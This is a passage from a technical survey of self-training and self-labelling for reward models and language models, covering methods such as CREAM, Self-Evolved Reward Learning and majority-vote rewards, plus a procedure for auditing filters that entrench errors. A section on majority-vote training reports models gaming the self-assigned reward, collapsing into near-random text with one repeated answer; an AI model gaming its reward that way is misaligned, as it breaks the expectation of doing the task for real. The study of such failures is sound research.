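Self-training can also reduce errors without further true labels. Wei and colleagues prove this for cases where wrong pseudo-labels have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Two images are neighbours if small changes, such as a crop or a shift in colour, can turn them into nearly the same image. The key assumption, called expansion, is that every small set *V* of images in a class *i* has a neighbourhood at least *c* times as large:

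$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\} \quad\text{whenever } P_i(V)\le a$$

Suppose the first model mislabels 5% of the cat images and *c* is 4. The neighbourhood of the mislabelled images then covers at least 20% of all cat images, and at least three quarters of the images in it have the right label. Because the training objective penalises the new model for giving different answers to altered versions of the same image, the model can't easily fit the wrong labels without also getting many of the correctly labelled neighbours wrong.

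The new model's error is at most

$$\text{Err}_{\text{new}} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}_{\text{old}} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where μ is the share of images for which a small change can alter the true class. The theorem requires the first model to be wrong on less than a third of every class and the expansion factor to be above 3. In the bound, *c* is either that factor or one divided by the highest error rate in any class, whichever is smaller.

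Wei and colleagues give an example with overlapping clouds of points in which every set of up to 16% of a class expands sixfold. If the first model is wrong on 10% of each class and μ is 0.5%, the new error is at most 0.4 × 10% + 2.4 × 0.5%, or 5.2%. If μ is above 2.5%, the bound is above 10% and no longer guarantees any improvement. The theorem also applies only to the best solution of the training objective, and Takahashi points out that it covers a single round, not repeated self-training.

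The result doesn't carry over easily to preference pairs. Many pairs are nearly tied, and a small change in wording can make the other reply better, so μ may be large. Group B makes up 20% of the pairs, so an expansion factor above 3 would require its neighbourhood to cover more than 60% of them. But mild rewording usually leaves the repeated words in place, so most neighbours of a pair in B are also in B and have the same wrong label.

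A developer who suspects the repetition is misleading the model could instead write versions of the replies without it and train the model to rank them in the same order. This would connect group B to pairs the model gets right, but it works only if removing the repetition doesn't change which reply is better.

### Fresh data and clear gaps

Oymak and Gulcu studied a simpler case, a linear classifier trained to separate two overlapping clouds of points. Their main experiment had 400 dimensions and only 20 labelled points. They compared self-training on a new batch of unlabelled points each round with self-training on the same batch for 20 rounds. Three rounds with new batches could give noticeably better accuracy than many rounds on the same batch.

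They explain that reusing the data can lead to a poor stable solution, which fresh samples help the model leave, and they identify this with confirmation bias. Part of the advantage of fresh samples may come from having more data, since three fresh batches contain three times as many points as one. Repeated training on a single batch was still better than one round on it.

The benefit also depends on a gap between the classes. Oymak and Gulcu prove that in one case without a gap, self-training with squared loss returns a classifier that makes the same predictions as the old one, for any confidence threshold and even with unlimited data. In that case, penalizing large weights or stopping training early restores the improvement. For example, with a noise level of 1, stopping after one step reduces the angle between the classifier and the best direction from 63° to 45°. With a gap, the new classifier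 can be much better than the old one.

Preference data probably has no clear gap between the two possible orders, because some pairs are nearly tied. A reward model can also lower its loss on pseudo-labels by multiplying all its scores by ten, without changing the order of any pair. The proof that this trivial solution exists doesn't depend on the clouds of points, so it applies to preference data too. A falling loss on pseudo-labels is therefore not evidence that the model is ordering more pairs correctly.

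A wide gap can also mislead the model. Oymak and Gulcu show an example in which the points separate more widely in a direction unrelated to their true classes. Self-training without labels then splits the points along that direction instead of by class. Similarly, if long and short replies differ more clearly than good and bad ones, a reward model could learn to score length instead of quality.

### Small steps and unbalanced classes

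Takahashi analysed self-training over hundreds of rounds in a similar setting, with a fresh batch in each round and true labels only at the start. With few rounds, the best strategy was to select confident predictions, turn them into nearly hard labels and make large updates to the model. With many rounds, soft labels and small updates worked better.

Small steps help because shrinking a step reduces its noise variance faster than its signal. A step a tenth as large adds a tenth of the signal but only a hundredth of the noise variance. Ten such steps on fresh data therefore give the same total signal as one large step, with a tenth of the noise variance.

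Takahashi follows *M*, the square of the cosine of the angle between the classifier's direction and the best one. In the limit of very small steps,

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = C\,M(1-M)$$

where *C* is positive if training adds some signal in each round. *M* then rises towards 1 from any starting point above 0, so a weak first model doesn't trap the direction. The analysis uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but its predictions agreed well with simulations.

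More rounds don't always help. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) finds that the error in linear regression first falls and then rises. Early rounds remove noise left over from the first fit, but later ones gradually lose the signal because the model trains only on its own predictions. In Takahashi's results, using smaller steps when there are more rounds avoids much of this loss. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) found that long training between updates was also harmful. When 1% of the data had labels, making 50 passes through the data before each relabelling reduced the F1-score for recognising emphasis in speech from about 0.45 to 0.24. Ten passes gave the most consistent results.

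Takahashi found that when one class was considerably larger than the other, self-training did much worse than training on true labels, even with small steps, though it still did better than training on the labelled data alone. The classifier adds a constant to its weighted sum of features, and the penalty on large weights shrinks the weights in every round but not the constant. Eventually the constant outweighs the features and pushes the predictions towards the larger class. Fixing the constant at its initial value and slowly moving from soft to definite labels made self-training do nearly as well as training on true labels, even when the smaller class had only 20% of the examples.

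This failure doesn't carry over to a Bradley-Terry reward model. The model subtracts one score from the other, so any constant added to both cancels out, and swapping the two outputs turns one class into the other. Imbalance between kinds of pairs is still a problem, as group B shows. *Keep It on a Leash* (2025) deals with rare classes by adding reliable pseudo-labels gradually, so that the class mix of the training data stays known. In its experiments, this method produced fewer wrong pseudo-labels than other methods. However, its theoretical argument assumes that the share of wrong pseudo-labels doesn't rise as the training set grows, which may not hold for a model that reinforces its own mistakes.

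### Errors that pass from one model to the next

Sometimes the data change while self-training is under way. Kumar and colleagues, in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020), study a sequence of datasets that lead step by step from the original kind of data to a new one. Only the first has true labels. The model trained on each dataset writes the labels for the next. In the notation of *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), a follow-up, the model for dataset *S_t* is

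$$h_t = \arg\min_{f}\sum_{x\in S_t}\ell\big(f(x),\,h_{t-1}(x)\big)$$

The true labels don't appear in this formula, so each model can inherit the mistakes of the one before it and add its own. As an illustration, if every step adds 2 percentage points of error, an initial error of 1% grows to 21% after ten steps. If every step instead multiplies the error by 1.5, it grows to 58%. Error grows more slowly when the shifts between datasets are small, because a model is more likely to label data correctly when it is close to what the model trained on.

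Takahashi notes that in the theory of Kumar and colleagues, self-training reaches the best classifier even after the data have shifted. The theory assumes unlimited unlabelled data at every step and a first model already close to the best one. A long chain therefore need not fail, but real training runs meet these conditions at best approximately.

The same chain can arise in RLHF, where training moves the chatbot towards replies that the reward model overrates. If the reward model also labels each new batch of replies, the next reward model learns its mistakes from those labels. Collecting some human labels on the newest replies at every stage would give each reward model evidence that doesn't come from the previous one.

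## Models that generate and judge their own comparisons

A reward model trained on a small set of human labels can label new pairs itself, as in SURF, the robot method that often did worst under patterned label errors. In *LEASE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) have a model generate the comparisons as well. Their robots learn from recorded movements without trying out new ones. The method starts from 100 labelled comparisons, whereas an earlier benchmark used 2,000.

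LEASE first trains a transition model, which predicts the situation that follows each action. The robot's current policy acts inside this model and produces pairs of imagined clips. Three reward models trained on the 100 labels then judge each pair, and the program keeps their pseudo-label only if

$$\bar p > \kappa_p \quad\text{and}\quad s < \kappa_\tau$$

Here *p̄* is the average probability the three models give the winning clip, *s* is the standard deviation of their probabilities, and the two κ values are thresholds. Suppose the models give the winning clip in one pair probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.55, and the winning clip in another pair 0.85, 0.83 and 0.81. Both averages are 0.83, so a confidence threshold treats the pairs alike, but *s* is 0.20 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second.

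The spread exposes mistakes that only one or two of the models make. But all three learned from the same 100 labels, and a mistake they share passes both tests. The theory allows for a share η of the pseudo-labels to be wrong. If no loss exceeds Ω, these errors can change the average loss on the pseudo-labeled pairs by at most ηΩ. Generating more pairs shrinks the sampling error in the bound but not ηΩ. Liu and colleagues assume a limit on η and report that the two tests lower η in practice. They also warn that strict thresholds leave a narrower range of clips to learn from.

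The training objective averages the loss separately over the human labels and the pseudo-labels, then adds the two averages, so the 100 human labels together carry as much weight as all the pseudo-labels. By the earlier calculation for trusted labels, that is easily enough to correct a misjudged group if the confidence threshold excludes most of that group's pseudo-labels. This weighting doesn't help with kinds of clips that are missing from the 100. The researchers report performance comparable to the baseline with fewer labels.

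### Self-Evolved Reward Learning

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, apply the idea to language. They train a seed reward model on 15% of the human labels, and the model then labels the remaining pairs. It gives every answer a probability of being good, and selects pairs by one of two rules:

- One answer is above 0.55 and the other below 0.45.
- If too few pairs meet that condition, the program takes pairs whose probabilities differ by more than 0.3, even if both answers look good or both look bad.

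Training stops if neither rule finds enough predictions, which on HH-RLHF means about 600. Otherwise, the model trains on the new pairs together with those from earlier rounds.

The first rule is lenient, since probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 correspond to scores only 0.4 points apart. A pair in group B, with a gap of 1 in the wrong direction, could have probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38 and would enter the training data in the first round. Huang and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds, but found that 0.55 and 0.45 gave the most consistent improvement.

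The table shows the percentage of test pairs that the reward models order correctly, averaged over three language models.

| Dataset | Seed, 15% of human labels | After self-labelling | All human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 57.5 | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| Summaries | 59.0 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 63.5 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| StackOverflow | 67.6 | 70.0 | 69.4 |

The models improve on the seed models by an average of 7.88 percentage points, which brings them within 0.3 points of models trained on all the human labels. The gain is smallest on StackOverflow, by far the largest dataset, probably because 15% of it is already a lot of data.

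The experiments run for three rounds, although the paper's cost estimate mentions four. The first round adds 4.54 points on average. The second adds the least and lowers the accuracy of Llama 2 13B on UltraFeedback. Huang and colleagues think the model had by then learned what it could from clear cases. In the third round they switch to the second rule, and accuracy rises again.

They also offer a proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next if the first model and its confident labels are both right more than half the time. The drop on UltraFeedback contradicts the conclusion, and the assumptions are too weak to support it. A model that orders 80% of pairs correctly can get worse by training on labels that are right 60% of the time. The example with 1,000 pairs also meets both assumptions, even though every pseudo-label in group B is wrong.

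Still, the loop did more than entrench early mistakes. On Chat Hard, the RewardBench category where Collaborative Reward Modeling lost ground at the highest noise rate, all three models trained on UltraFeedback scored higher than their seed models, with Llama 3 8B rising from 44.1 to 58.2. Some of the gain could come from extra training, because there was no control in which a seed model trained for longer on its original human labels.

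More human labels raised accuracy further. With 60% of the HH-RLHF labels as a seed, Llama 3 8B reached 71.8%, compared with 70.5% when it used all the labels and no self-labelling. The source of the seed labels mattered less than their number. With a 15% seed, accuracy was 67.6% when GPT-4o wrote the labels and 68.6% when people did.

### Language models that mark their own answers

Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. Here the model that learns from the comparisons also writes the answers and decides which one wins:

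1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The same model, now acting as judge, scores them.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair.
4. The model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, and the next round begins.

Training a model on its own comparisons can work because judging an answer is sometimes easier than producing one. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 equals 8,051 takes one multiplication. A model that can recognise better answers than it usually writes can improve by training on its own judgments. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, expect this advantage in mathematics, games and tasks with a definite goal. The advantage is less obvious for comparisons of tone or tact, where a model that can't write a tactful reply may not recognise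 one either.

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, tested the procedure on versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with about 7 billion parameters. When they prompted such models to score answers, performance fell in the first round. They therefore switched to an implicit reward, which compares the current model with a fixed copy of its starting version:

$$r(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

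π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that a model writes answer *y* to prompt *x*, so an answer scores well if training has made the model more likely to write it. An AI judge's tendency to favour its own outputs is known as self-preference, and the implicit reward has something close to it built in. If one round of training makes long answers more likely, the next round's judge will tend to prefer long answers, whether or not they are better.

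Wang and colleagues trace the accumulating error to overconfident labels. Suppose two answers are equally good, but their rewards happen to differ by 0.1. The model gives the higher-scoring answer a 52% chance of winning, but that answer is labeled the winner, so training pushes its probability toward 100%. By the next round, the model prefers that answer because of a chance difference in reward.

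A label the model assigns always matches that model's own preference, so its loss starts at or below 0.69 and training lowers it further. The paper proves that the loss converges over the rounds, because neither labelling nor training can raise it. As with iterative trimmed loss minimisation, the loss converges even if the labels are wrong.

### How CREAM softens its labels

If a preference is an accident, an earlier version of the model may have ranked the same answers differently. CREAM has the current model and the previous one each rank five answers to every prompt, and compares the rankings with Kendall's τ. Five answers form ten pairs, so

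$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreements}-\text{disagreements}}{10}, \qquad C = \frac{\tau+1}{2}$$

If the two versions order eight of the ten pairs the same way, τ is 0.6 and *C* is 0.8. The consistency rate *C* is simply the share of pairs on which they agree. The program averages it over all the prompts in the round and trains on both possible labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}(\text{best beats worst}) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{worst beats best})$$

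When *C* is 0.8, training aims for an 80% chance that the best answer wins, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. This is label smoothing with the amount set by the model's own stability. Wang and colleagues want the model to learn mainly from pairs it ranks consistently, but because *C* is an average, pairs with an obvious winner get the same smoothing as pairs that are nearly tied.

They followed Llama 3 for five rounds. The table gives its average accuracy, in per cent, on five sets of questions about science, social situations and arithmetic.

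| | Self-rewarding, no softening | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 80.24 | 80.24 |
| Round 1 | 80.99 | 81.72 |
| Round 2 | 80.71 | 83.37 |
| Round 3 | 79.32 | 83.65 |
| Round 4 | 75.55 | 83.08 |
| Round 5 | 68.59 | 82.73 |

Without softening, the score rises by less than one point over the loop and then falls by more than twelve. With CREAM, it peaks in the third round and then falls by about one point. The weaker Llama 2 never benefits from the plain loop, and its score drops from 49.35 to 40.08 in two rounds. With CREAM, it ends at 50.51.

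Much of CREAM's benefit for Llama 2 comes from softening itself. With a fixed, hand-picked value of *C*, Llama 2 scored 49.95, which preserved about 95% of CREAM's advantage over the plain loop. Llama 3 scored 81.29 with a fixed value, which preserved only about a fifth of the advantage, so measuring *C* in each round seems to matter for that model. The paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between runs.

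In the plain loop, the consistency *C* between the first two versions of Llama 3 was 0.39. Two random rankings would agree on half the pairs, so these versions disagreed more than chance would produce. They chose the same best and the same worst answer for only 3% of prompts, against 5% by chance. For CREAM, the paper reports 0.73 in one table and 0.39 in another, apparently for the same two versions. If 0.39 is correct, the reversed label has the larger weight, and training would teach the model to prefer its worst answer.

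### Can an earlier self reveal an error?

Comparing two versions of a model reveals preferences that change between them, but it can miss an error present from the start. If the first version already favours replies that repeat the user's words, the second probably does too. The two versions then agree, so *C* is high and the labels are softened only slightly. Between CREAM's second and third versions *C* was 0.92, so training aimed for a 92% probability that the model's chosen answer was better, whether or not it was. Softening the labels stops the score gap at 2.44 instead of letting it grow, which leaves the error easier to reverse, but the evidence to reverse it has to come from outside the loop.

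Training also creates agreement between consecutive versions, because each version learns from labels the previous one wrote. Wang and colleagues expect consecutive versions to behave alike. *C* was 0.89 between the versions from rounds 3 and 4, while accuracy fell from 83.65 to 83.08.

Wang and colleagues also tested an outside reward model, both as a check on Llama's labels and as the labeller. In the first round, using it in place of the model's earlier self to calculate *C*, while Llama still chose the winners, changed Llama 2's score from 48.8 to 50.2 and Llama 3's from 81.7 to 81.6. When the outside model chose the winners, with some help from the benchmarks' own answers, Llama 2 reached 58.9 and Llama 3 reached 83.1. The outside model therefore helped Llama 2 far more as a labeller than as a check. Llama 3 gained less from the outside labels, and after two rounds it scored higher with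 CREAM (83.4) than with those labels (82.1).

### Selecting by margin or uncertainty

SeRA and UPO select pairs instead of softening every label by the same amount. SeRA selects them by implicit reward margin, the gap between the implicit rewards of the two answers, and UPO selects them by the model's uncertainty about which answer is better.

Either criterion can exclude the accidental winner with a gap of 0.1, so both address the problem CREAM identifies, one pair at a time. They differ when the margin is large but unreliable. If repeated estimates of a pair's gap were 5, 4 and −3, a margin rule might keep the pair because the average is 2, whereas an uncertainty rule would be more likely to drop it.

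A consistent mistake passes both the margin rule and the uncertainty rule. If every estimate puts the wrong answer 3 points ahead, the margin is large and the uncertainty is low. For a pair that already has a human label, the margin rule is also nearly the same as small-loss selection.

Wang and colleagues tested a related use of disagreement. They trained three versions of Llama 3 with different learning rates and used all three as judges. After two rounds, ranking each answer by its lowest reward, which penalises answers the versions disagree about, scored 80.98, and ranking by the average reward scored 81.34. Both were only slightly better than the plain loop's 80.71. The three versions had the same starting point and similar training, so they probably shared many mistakes. Dropping the uncertain pairs altogether, instead of combining the judges' rewards, might work better.

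### Training on the majority answer

For questions with a definite answer, a model can do without a judge and reward the attempts that match its own most common answer. This kind of voting works well when wrong answers are scattered. If 30% of the attempts are right and no single wrong answer gets more than 10%, the right one wins. Voting on preference pairs requires more than half of the votes to be right, because there are only two possible verdicts and every wrong vote goes to the same one.

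*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on any single question, training with this reward drives the probability of the model's likeliest answer to 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose that 45% of a model's attempts are right, but its most common answer is right on 60% of the questions. If training affects each question separately, accuracy rises to 60% and stays there, while the reward the model gives itself rises to 100%. Accuracy can rise further only if learning on one question also helps with others.

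Shafayat and colleagues observed the rise when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 attempts per question and tested it on competition problems that were not in the training data. Peak accuracy was about double the starting model's with each of the three training sets. With two of them, MATH and a collection of older competition problems, it matched the peak reached with true answers.

The third set, DAPO, has about 17,400 problems, and the researchers followed this run for longer. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training on true answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed, while accuracy with true answers kept rising slowly. Training for more than two passes through MATH also led to a collapse, so the problem isn't specific to DAPO.

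At the moment of collapse, the self-assigned reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its starting version. Its outputs had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This maximizes the reward, because identical answers always match the majority. The model also fails questions it used to answer correctly, which makes this a different failure from a wrong majority on a single hard question.

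Some models never reach a useful peak. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen and Llama models under scarce data, noisy rewards and rewards derived from the model's own outputs. Qwen improved on new mathematics and science problems in all three settings, while Llama quickly learned to earn the reward but gained little else. In training on just eight mathematics problems with correct answers, the reward of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B levelled off after 302 steps, by which time its score on a separate test had risen by 29.7 points. The reward of Llama 3.2 3B levelled off after 55 steps, with a gain of 10.8 points.

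Rahman and colleagues attribute this to what the models learned before reinforcement learning. The models that generalised wrote reasoning that supported their answers. The variety of their answers did not by itself predict generalisation. Fine-tuning a Llama model on worked reasoning, after extra pretraining on mathematics, enabled it to improve in all three settings. Shafayat and colleagues used only a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, so their early gains may not carry over to a model with weaker preparation.

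Several newer methods try to make the vote more reliable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Co-Rewarding, which looks for agreement across related questions and uses a slowly updated teacher, and TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. According to this overview, such safeguards reduce confirmation bias, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Rewording a question can expose an unstable answer, much as comparison with an earlier version of the model can in CREAM, but a mistake that persists across rewordings still wins the vote. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, using a small set of questions with known answers to find when performance peaks. This keeps the gains of the first few hundred steps but requires some outside labels.

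## Checking a run for self-reinforced errors

A small set of outside labels can also show whether a filter has entrenched a mistake in a reward model. The check starts before training, because a model may memorise any label it trains on. Researchers have tested some of the steps below, but the full procedure is an inference from the evidence in the earlier sections.

### Before training: set pairs aside

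Zhang and colleagues suggest that, in practice, human experts or a stronger language model re-annotate a random 5% of the pairs to estimate the noise rate. They didn't test this, because they had flipped the labels in their experiments themselves and already knew the rate. The sample has to stay out of both training and filtering. If the filter can remove pairs from it, the remaining pairs will be those whose labels already match the model's preferences.

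The number of pairs matters more than the percentage. At a noise rate of 30%, a sample of *n* pairs has a 95% margin of error of

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{n}}$$

HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training pairs, so a 5% sample contains roughly 8,050 pairs and gives a margin of error of 1 percentage point. In the example with 1,000 pairs, a 5% sample contains only 50, and the margin is 13 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points requires a sample of about 320 pairs.

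The re-annotators shouldn't see the original label or the model's scores, and they need a "no clear winner" option. Zhang and colleagues inspected pairs whose loss varied widely during training and found many that people struggle to tell apart. Without that option, re-annotators would have to guess on such pairs, and about half their guesses would look like label errors.

The developer also has to decide in advance how to sort the pairs into types, such as by topic, annotator or difference in length. Group B, where one reply repeats the user's words, shows up only if the developer records repetition. Sorting pairs by how their loss changes during training also helps, because the developer doesn't have to guess which feature matters.

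### During training: three records

The first record is the share of labels the filter keeps in each type of pair. In the example, the filter keeps 70% of the labels in group A and 30% in group B, which the model orders wrongly. A low share is a warning, but you can't tell from it alone whether the model is wrong, because the filter would also keep 30% if the model were right about every pair in a group and 70% of the labels were wrong.

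It also helps to count how many dropped pairs return to training each round. Returning pairs mean the scores in a group are still changing. If none return, the group has settled, but possibly on the wrong order.

The most direct sign that an error is hardening is the model's growing confidence on held-out pairs that it ranks wrongly, as judged by the re-annotators. If the average score gap on these pairs widens from 1 to 3, the probability the model assigns to the better reply falls from 27% to 5%. Arazo and colleagues observed this growing confidence in image classifiers during pseudo-labelling. It is an inference that any of these records can reveal such errors in preference filters.

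### Measures that improve while the error hardens

Training loss, average purity and agreement with the kept labels can all look good in a run that has gone wrong. The table tracks the 1,000 pairs, assuming every score gap starts at 1 and grows to 3 after filtering.

| Measure | Before filtering | After filtering | After more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training loss | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
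| Purity | 70% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Agreement with the training labels | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Probability of the better reply in group B | 27% | 27% | 5% |

At first, the loss falls only because the filter removes high-loss labels. Agreement reaches 100% because the filter keeps only labels that match the model's order. Purity does measure correctness, but group A dominates the average.

Held-out labels are more informative if nobody has filtered them, even when many are wrong. In group B, the model agrees with 30% of such labels, while a model with the right order would agree with 70%. Shen and Sanghavi used this kind of evidence to pick their best model, with validation labels that had the same pattern of errors as the training labels. This check fails when most labels in a group are wrong. In the earlier group of 375 pairs, 80% of the labels favour a worse but more confident reply, so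 a model with the wrong order would agree with 80% of the held-out labels and one with the right order would agree with 20%.

### After training: audit the dropped labels

An audit should include both kept and dropped labels, because the dropped ones show which correct labels the filter has discarded. A complete audit of the 1,000 pairs would give the following results.

| Pairs | Kept labels that are wrong | Dropped labels that are right |
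|---|---|---|
| All | 60 of 620 (9.7%) | 140 of 380 (36.8%) |
| Group A | 0 of 560 | 0 of 240 |
| Group B | 60 of 60 | 140 of 140 |

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses two measures that suit this audit. The detection rate is the share of wrong labels that a method flags, and the swamping rate is the share of right labels that it flags. Overall, the filter flags 80% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones, but in group B it flags none of the wrong labels and all of the right ones.

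A filter raises the share of correct labels in a group only if the labels it keeps there are correct more often than the ones it drops. Across all the pairs, 90.3% of the kept labels and 36.8% of the dropped labels are correct, so the filter raises the share overall. In group B it lowers the share to zero, because all the kept labels are wrong and all the dropped ones are correct.

In practice, a developer can afford to check only a sample. For 100 randomly chosen dropped labels, the margin of error is

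$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.368\times 0.632}{100}} \approx 0.095$$

or about 9 points either way. The audit would therefore put the share of right labels at roughly 27% to 46%. That is precise enough to show that the filter discards many good labels. About 37 of the 100 would come from group B, so sorting the results by type would also show where the problem is.

A rarer group needs its own sample. If it accounts for 2% of the dropped labels, an audit of 100 contains about two of them. Even if every label dropped from that group is right, the group adds only 2 points to the overall share of dropped labels that are right, well within the margin of error. Two right labels out of two are also compatible with a true share for the group as low as 22%. If the developer instead draws 20 dropped labels from the group and all are right, the group's true share is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. Twenty labels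 are enough to detect a group whose dropped labels were all right, but measuring a share near one half to within 10 points takes about 100.

Among 20 groups, about one will look unusual by chance at the 95% level, so it is worth drawing a second sample from a suspicious group before changing the filter.

### Compare with other runs

An unfiltered run shows whether the filter helped. In Yeh and Li's benchmark, 30 of the 52 combinations of cleaning method and dataset gave a lower average reward than no cleaning. Their other measure, the share of comparisons that the new model wins or ties, can hide such a failure. On PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping the labels that a majority of public reward models disagreed with roughly halved the average reward, but the new model still won or tied 55% of comparisons. A third run that drops the same number of pairs at random would separate the effect of the selection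 from the effect of having less data.

Comparing one filtered run with one unfiltered run may not settle the question. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, RIME's return on Walker with 30% random noise had a standard deviation of 177 over five runs. If unfiltered runs vary as much, the difference in return between one run of each kind has a standard deviation of 250. With five runs of each, the standard error of the difference in mean return is still 112.

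Repeating the filtered run with another seed tests whether an error came from chance, such as the starting weights or the order of the data. The two models should be compared pair by pair, because they can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. If both order 80% of pairs correctly, they disagree on 32% of pairs when their mistakes are independent and on none when their mistakes are the same.

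Repeating a run with a second seed can't show that the run is free of self-reinforced errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that the errors of language-model judges had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 when the judges differed only in their training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

### The cost of a wrong noise rate

Many filters drop a fixed share of the data, so their results depend on an estimate of the noise rate. Shen and Sanghavi tested wrong estimates on their small set of handwritten digits with systematic label errors. The table gives test accuracy in per cent when the filter keeps 5, 10 or 15 percentage points less than the true share of clean labels.

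| Clean share | No filter | 5 points too low | 10 points too low | 15 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.7 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 79.8 |
| 70% | 80.7 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 88.0 |
| 80% | 89.9 | 91.9 | 90.9 | 89.1 |
| 90% | 92.4 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 |

When 40% of the labels were wrong, even the worst estimate gave a result 13 points better than no filter. When 10% were wrong, an estimate 10 points too low already made filtering harmful, because the filter had few errors to remove and discarded many good images. An accurate estimate therefore matters most when the data is fairly clean. The experiment covers only filters that keep too little, so it doesn't show what happens when a filter keeps too much.

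The results for reward models are similar at a moderate noise rate. With 20% of the labels flipped, Zhang and colleagues' reward models scored 77.1, 76.2 and 77.2 on RewardBench when they dropped 10%, 20% and 30% of each batch. Dropping 40% lowered the score to 71.5, below the 72.6 they got from the same ordering of pairs with no filter. Their results with 40% of the labels flipped showed that a very cautious filter isn't always safe either.

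Methods built for flipped labels can also lose accuracy when no labels are flipped, as they did in simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. A regression that trims away part of the data had a relative error of 0.722, more than twice that of two methods that keep the data but allow for flips.

### Re-annotators who share the original errors

The estimate also depends on how accurate the re-annotators are. If they make independent mistakes on 10% of pairs and the true noise rate is 30%, they will disagree with the original labels on 34% of pairs. A developer who knows the re-annotators' error rate can recover the true noise rate by subtracting 0.1 from the disagreement rate and dividing by 0.8.

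Shared mistakes are much worse. Suppose the re-annotators also always prefer the confident reply in the group of 375 pairs, where 300 of the original labels are wrong. They confirm the 300 wrong labels and reject the 75 right ones, so the estimated noise rate for the whole dataset is 7.5% instead of 30%. The filter drops exactly those 75 labels. In the audit, every dropped label counts as wrong and every kept label as right, even though filtering has lowered purity.

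Adding more language models as re-annotators helps less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues convert *n* judges with an average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The ten judges, built from five small open models, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of pairs from RewardBench, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, these three models had an average accuracy of 71%, measured against the dataset's own labels. If those labels are right, the models' 29% error rate is about as high as the noise rate an audit is meant to measure.

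It is unclear how much choosing models from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they have the same developer or base architecture. But among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested on RewardBench, errors had a correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. Mixing strong and weak models did more to reduce shared errors. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, although the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

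Even a different kind of judge may repeat the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The language models also repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Disagreement among the human raters may explain part of this, according to the paper.

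The developer should count several votes on one pair as one observation when calculating a margin of error. In resampled panels of 100 pairs, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference 79% of the time when they treated every vote as independent, but 52% of the time when they treated each pair as one observation.

One recommendation is to use a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share. If the suspected bias is towards confident replies, experts could check the facts in each reply before choosing, or compare the replies after they have been rewritten in a neutral tone. These two checks are inferences, and neither helps if the experts don't know which bias to look for.

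### Match the response to the finding

| Finding | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The filter drops right labels in a group, but the score gaps are still small | Loosen the threshold | Cheng and colleagues tested lenient thresholds from the start of training; loosening one later is an inference |
| In one group, dropped labels are right more often than kept ones | Readmit the group's dropped pairs and stop filtering that group | Inference |
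| The model has become more confident in audited errors | Readmit the pairs, then restart from an earlier model | Shen and Sanghavi restart every round as a precaution; restarting after an audit is an inference |
| Most of the original labels in a group are wrong | Buy new labels for that group | Experiments support buying labels to correct pseudo-labels; the use here is an inference |
| An unfiltered run does as well overall and in the audited groups | Stop filtering | Direct comparisons on images, robot tasks and language models |

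Loosening the threshold works best early. A threshold of 20% readmits the correct labels in group B while the gap is 1, but once the gap reaches 3, readmitting them would require a threshold below 5%.

Readmitting the 140 dropped pairs in group B gives a training set of 760 pairs, 700 of them correctly labeled. Overall purity rises from 90.3% to 92.1%, and purity in B returns to 70%. Readmission has to come before any restart, because a new model trained on the old selection would be trained on only the 60 wrong labels in B and could learn the same mistake again.

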